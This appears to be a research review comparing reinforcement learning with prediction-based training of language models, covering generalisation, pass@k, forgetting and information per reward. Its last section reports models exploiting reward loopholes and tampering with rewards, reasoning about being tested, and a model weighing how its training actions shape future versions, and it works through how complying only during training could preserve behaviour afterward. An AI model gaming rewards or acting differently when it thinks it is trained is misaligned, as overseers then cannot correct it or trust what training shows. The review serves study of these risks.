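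A clean test of whether prediction alone can produce goal-directed behaviour needs a model trained only by prediction, on text that no reinforcement-trained model helped to write. Web pages now include a lot of chatbot output, so a new base model that pursues a goal could be copying chatbots that learned to do so from reward.

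## What changes when reinforcement learning follows pretraining

Models trained only by prediction, on text free of chatbot output, are now hard to find, so in most experiments researchers take a pretrained model, train some copies further with log loss and others with reinforcement learning, and compare the results. Reinforcement learning nearly always starts from a predictor, because an untrained network would almost never write an answer that earns a reward. So these experiments can show what reinforcement learning adds to prediction, but not what it would do alone.

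Reinforcement learning after pretraining usually changes several things at once. The copy trained by reinforcement learning learns from its own samples and receives a reward, with credit assigned across the whole answer. The copy trained with log loss normally learns from answers that people or a stronger model wrote, which may contain information missing from the other copy's training. The two copies may also use different amounts of computation.

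### When worked solutions are rare

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, constructed a task that prediction fails to teach and reinforcement learning then teaches quickly. Each document begins with a row of numbers, all +1 or −1, and ends with their product. Long documents work out the product one number at a time, and short ones give only the result. For the numbers +1 −1 −1 +1 −1, the two kinds continue like this:

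| Kind of document | Text after the numbers |
|---|---|
| Long | +1 −1 +1 +1 −1, end |
| Short | −1, end |

To predict each step of a long document, a model only has to multiply the last result by the next number. To predict a short document, it has to combine all the numbers at once, and researchers believe neural networks need exponentially many examples to learn to do this.

In one experiment, each document contained 50 numbers and a quarter of the documents were long. After about ten million examples, a transformer that always chose the most probable token was still no more accurate than guessing. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100% with comparatively few examples, and its answers grew from one token to 50.

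The pretrained model could already do the task, though. When it sampled from its probabilities instead, it wrote a long, correct answer about a quarter of the time and otherwise a short guess, which was right half the time. That gave an accuracy of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%.

Always choosing the most probable token hides this ability. Every long answer starts by repeating the first number, and so do half of the short ones, by chance. An accurate predictor that can't compute the short answers therefore gives that token a probability of 0.625. Once it has written the token, the probability that the answer is long is 0.25/0.625 = 0.4. Stopping is more probable, at 0.6, so the model stops. By the same calculation, it stops too early whenever fewer than a third of the documents are long. The transformers began to fail at about that proportion.

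Tsilivis and colleagues explain the improvement most simply for STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. The model's long answers are all correct, but only half of its short ones are. Discarding the wrong answers therefore doubles the odds of a long answer in the next round of training data. The share of long answers rises from 0.25 to 0.4 in one round, which takes it above a third. If only 1% of the documents had been long, passing a third would have taken six rounds.

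This result depends on both the reward and the model's own samples. Filtering the corpus for correctness would remove nothing, because every document in it is correct, and training on the model's outputs without a filter would leave the proportions unchanged. The horizon matters too, because the decision to keep writing after the first token gets credit only through the reward for the final answer. None of this was necessary when the text was better suited to the task. When three quarters of the documents were long, the model learned the task quickly from ordinary pretraining.

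Multiplication gave similar results. When a quarter or a tenth of the pretraining examples included the intermediate steps, GPT-2 networks had close to 0% accuracy before reinforcement learning and could reach 100% after it. But with seven-digit numbers and steps in a tenth of the examples, the networks never learned the procedure during pretraining, and reinforcement learning also failed.

In a more realistic test, Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on grade-school mathematics problems, only 5% of which came with reasoning. The model's accuracy levelled off below that of a copy trained with reasoning for every problem. Reinforcement learning soon closed the gap, and the model then kept improving, producing solutions unlike those in the fine-tuning data. The researchers suspect that these later gains draw on the original pretraining.

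### When the rules change

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained copies of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning under one rule and tested them under another. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt included the rule each time, and both methods used equal computation from the same starting point.

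| Task under the new rule | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown as an image | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The card scores are the percentage of games solved, and the navigation scores are the percentage of correct steps. The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% is so large that the fine-tuned model had probably learned to give compass directions whatever the prompt asked for.

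Changes in appearance had similar effects. Before training, the model solved 23.6% of games with red cards. Training on black cards raised this to 41.2% with reinforcement learning and lowered it to 13.7% with fine-tuning.

The experiment doesn't show which feature of reinforcement learning helped. During reinforcement learning, but not fine-tuning, a checker reported what was wrong with an incorrect answer and the model could try again. With one round of checking, reinforcement learning improved performance on the text card game under the new rule by only 0.48 percentage points. With ten rounds and the same total computation, the improvement was 5.99 points. This comparison is the closest any of these experiments comes to varying the horizon, but each extra round also gave the model more information.

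"Memorizes" is also too strong a description of what training on log loss does in general. Chu and colleagues had to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning could work, because the original model wrote rambling answers that the checker couldn't score. When they fine-tuned the model too much first, reinforcement learning couldn't restore its performance under the new rule.

The choice of examples may explain part of the gap. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes narrowing it by filtering the fine-tuning data. It also notes that small models fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers can reason better than those trained by reinforcement learning.

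### New abilities or more reliable ones

In the multiplication task, the right procedure was already in the pretrained model, and reinforcement learning made the model use it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this is what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards generally does. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success is

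1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In an invented example with two problems, training makes an easy one more reliable and a hard one less so:

| Model | Easy problem | Hard problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.02 | 26% | 99.7% |
| After training | 0.9 | 0.001 | 45% | 61% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that included images. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their starting models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On one set of mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

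Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the working behind every correct answer to the grade-school problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had solved 25 of these problems and had at least one sound solution for 24 of them. It also gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, although the researchers checked this on only two problems.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on outputs from DeepSeek's R1 did better than its base model at every k. Fine-tuning with log loss seems to have added abilities where reinforcement learning hadn't, because the data came from a stronger model. But R1 had itself gone through reinforcement learning, so some of what the smaller model copied may have come from reinforcement learning.

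Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute the conclusion but not the measurements. Training typically samples about eight attempts per problem. If even one succeeds, the estimated chance of success per attempt is at least 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is practically 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied.

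In their own run with a 7-billion-parameter model, this happened mostly late in training. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, average pass@1 on two sets of problems rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it could no longer solve a larger number that the base model could.

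When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. The updates could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, since there were no right ones to reinforce. Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives most of its weight to such problems.

| Training | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
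|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain from 53.3% to 63.3% is three problems. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and no finite number of failures can prove that it lacked the ability.

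Long solutions make the distinction even less clear. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that small errors compound over a chain of steps. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes a 20-step solution about once in 27,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem it almost never solved before.

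Other 2026 replies try to determine when each outcome occurs. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) presents a theorem that the base model overtakes the trained one if and only if training worsens performance on enough of the hardest problems. This would reconcile Yue and colleagues' results with those of ProRL, a study in which prolonged reinforcement learning kept the trained model ahead.

According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training helps when the model's most common answer is correct and does harm when the correct answer is present but less common. Limited sampling may be one reason. An answer with a probability of 2% is missing from a batch of eight attempts 85% of the time, so training often cannot reinforce it.

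The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that the outcome of reinforcement learning depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. Reinforcement learning refines what the model can already do and may add new behaviour near the limit of its ability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) provides some evidence that training changed which answers a model gave without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

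Both sides compare a trained model with the model it started from, so they measure the effect of the whole training stage and can't separate the effects of the samples, the reward and the horizon. Yue and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, and they suggest that more training, better exploration or tasks with many rounds of interaction could change the result. Their findings don't establish a limit on what larger models can learn from reward.

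### How far the model moves

Training a model on a new task can damage its older abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. The comparison used the same prompts for both methods and dozens of settings for each. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their performance on unrelated tests, while the fine-tuned models lost a lot. This agrees with Bansal and colleagues' experiments on models saved partway through pretraining.

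Reinforcement learning differs from fine-tuning in that it uses the model's own samples and learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions to separate the effects of these two differences.

| Method | Uses the model's own samples | Learns from wrong answers | Loss of older abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Smaller |
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | Yes | No | Smaller |
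| Fine-tuning | No | No | Larger |
| SimPO, a method that compares right and wrong answers | No | Yes | Larger |

Training on the models' own samples made the difference. The second method amounts to fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers with log loss, so log loss doesn't necessarily cause much forgetting. This experiment isolates a single feature more clearly than any other in this area.

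Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the reduced forgetting to the fact that a model trained on its own samples stays closer to where it started. They measured this distance as the KL divergence between the original and trained models' answers on the new task. The distance accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image-recognition network, it accounted for 96%, more than any measure of how much the parameters or internal activations had changed.

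In the small language, for example, if a document succeeds by ending in B, many policies succeed every time and receive full marks from the checker. A model that starts from the language's probabilities and keeps only its successes learns to write AB and BB in a ratio of 3 to 4. Its KL divergence from the original is 0.36 nats, the lowest possible for a policy that always succeeds. The divergence is 0.92 nats for a model fine-tuned on demonstrations that all happen to be BB, and 1.20 nats for one fine-tuned only on AB.

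Shenfeld and colleagues prove a more general version for policy gradients, under assumptions that large networks don't strictly meet. KL divergence isn't symmetric, and their proof uses a different direction from the one that predicted forgetting best. Measured in the latter direction, all three policies above are infinitely far from the original, because none of them ever produces AA. The two directions predicted forgetting about equally well in the image experiment, so the mismatch is more a gap in the theory than a conflict with the results.

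The image task required the network to say whether a digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels were closest to the original network's predictions. Ordinary fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so training on the model's own samples is not the only way to stay close to the original model.

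*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, and with fine-tuning on answers from a model trained that way. But KL divergence predicted the loss of older abilities less well there, with a correlation of only 0.52. Staying close to the original model probably matters, but it doesn't fully explain why some models forget less.

### How much each stage contributes

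Reinforcement learning can make a model far more useful while leaving it close to the pretrained model, so researchers disagree about how much each stage contributes. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information each kind of training supplies. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from one prediction. Later in training, the next token is usually easier to guess and supplies about 3 bits. A reward for success or failure supplies at most 1 bit, however long the attempt was.

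| Training | Tokens per signal | Information per token, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, at the start | 1 | 16 bits |
| Prediction, for most of training | 1 | About 3 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on answers of 10,000 tokens | 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks of a million tokens | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 bits |

The model gets the full bit only when it succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10%, the average falls to 0.47 bits because most failures are expected.

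Ord calls these upper limits. A model may not absorb everything in the text, and much of the text is worth little. Whether an attempt succeeded, however, nearly always matters for the task. Partial credit can also supply more than one bit, as RLP's graded reward does. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning can still teach a narrow skill in great depth but will bring fewer unexpected abilities in untrained areas.

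This supports Steven Byrnes's view that language models get most of their capabilities from imitation. He estimates that reinforcement learning might supply only 0.01% of the information a model gets from training, even if it used half of the computation. His view is also supported by the mostly readable reasoning that models still write. They learn to write this way from human text, and a reward for the final answer does nothing to keep the steps readable. If reinforcement learning had replaced what the models learned from imitation, their reasoning would probably look much stranger.

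The strongest objection is that bits differ greatly in importance. Many of the bits a model learns in pretraining encode facts such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for. A change in the model's goals, or in how it chooses between strategies, might take very few bits and affect its behaviour much more. Readable reasoning is also limited evidence, because a model could use new internal methods and still express the results in ordinary language.

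Another objection is based on how developers allocate computation. If they put it where it helps most, their heavy use of it for reinforcement learning suggests that the last hour of reinforcement learning helps about as much as the last hour of pretraining. Reinforcement learning could still contribute little in total, because pretraining's easiest gains came earlier. But the comparison does show that a count of bits is a poor guide to what developers should do next.

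The amount of information also doesn't determine how much the parameters change. A single reward can adjust the probability of every token in a long answer. Some researchers had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's parameters, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to rounding. The software stored numbers with low precision, so very small changes disappeared. With higher precision, the models performed the same, but the changes were no longer confined to a few parameters.

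### Rewards, loopholes and goals

If a few bits can change what a model tries to achieve, even narrow training could have broad effects. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, and it then behaved more selfishly than the original model in unrelated tests, including one where a player decides how to share money with someone who has no say.

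This shows that training with reward can change a model's behavior beyond the task, but not that reward is necessary for the change, because the comparison was with the original model. Fine-tuning another copy on written records of players who defect might have made it equally selfish.

The case for reward is stronger when a model finds a strategy that nobody demonstrated. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models played four games with hidden loopholes, such as a score that didn't quite measure the intended task or a reward that the model could tamper with. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Fine-tuning on honest solutions would give a model no examples of the loophole to copy. In reinforcement learning, the model can find the loophole through its own attempts, and the reward then trains it to use the loophole again. This doesn't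 require a long horizon if a single action is enough to exploit the loophole.

Models can also reason openly about what will earn a reward, which researchers at OpenAI call metagaming. The researchers observed elaborate examples in some scenarios by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at improving capabilities. A model might correctly recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that always following instructions earns the reward. The reasoning was sometimes so involved that the researchers couldn't tell whether the model thought it was being tested.

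Some models reason about later training as well. In October 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally considers how its actions in training will affect future models (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* describes similar evidence, including models that refer to later checkpoints as future versions of themselves.

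A model that reasons it can preserve its behavior by complying during training can be right only if training uses its own outputs. Suppose a model usually refuses a certain kind of request, and a faulty reward gives 1 for complying and 0 for refusing. If the model complies in three of four attempts, the average reward is 0.75. The refusal scores below that average, so GRPO gives it a negative advantage and makes refusing less likely. If the model instead complies in all four attempts because it expects to be in training, every advantage is zero and the update changes nothing. The model could then keep refusing whenever it thinks training is over.

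In pretraining, the document determines which token each update makes more likely. A model can make the update smaller by predicting that token well, but it can't choose a different token. The thought "if I write this, later versions will write it more often" is therefore false in pretraining, but may be true in reinforcement learning. It may also be true when developers fine-tune a model on its own filtered answers, or when its published text ends up in a later corpus. This depends on the model training on its own samples, which can happen even with log loss.

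GLM-5.3 meets this condition because its developer, Z.ai, trained it by reinforcement learning on its own attempts at tasks in a large and varied set of simulated workspaces, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But this doesn't explain where the reasoning came from. The return for an attempt normally counts only rewards within that attempt, so training doesn't directly reward protecting a later checkpoint. A tendency that reduces how much updates change it could still persist because training fails to remove it.

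Anders suggests in *are ais more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode* that pretraining may lead models, early in reinforcement learning, to pursue rewards for every copy that shares their parameters, because human text usually refers to an AI by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual. Training a model to keep a consistent character could strengthen this tendency.

To find where such reasoning comes from, researchers could count how often it appears in checkpoints saved before and during reinforcement learning. If it were already common in the fine-tuned model, it would more likely come from imitation. If it appeared only later, they could train another copy with log loss on a fixed set of another model's successful answers, with this kind of reasoning removed. If the reasoning developed only in the copy that learned from its own attempts, that would suggest it came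 from reinforcement learning on those attempts. To separate the effect of the samples from the effect of the reward, researchers would need to train one more copy on its own unfiltered answers.
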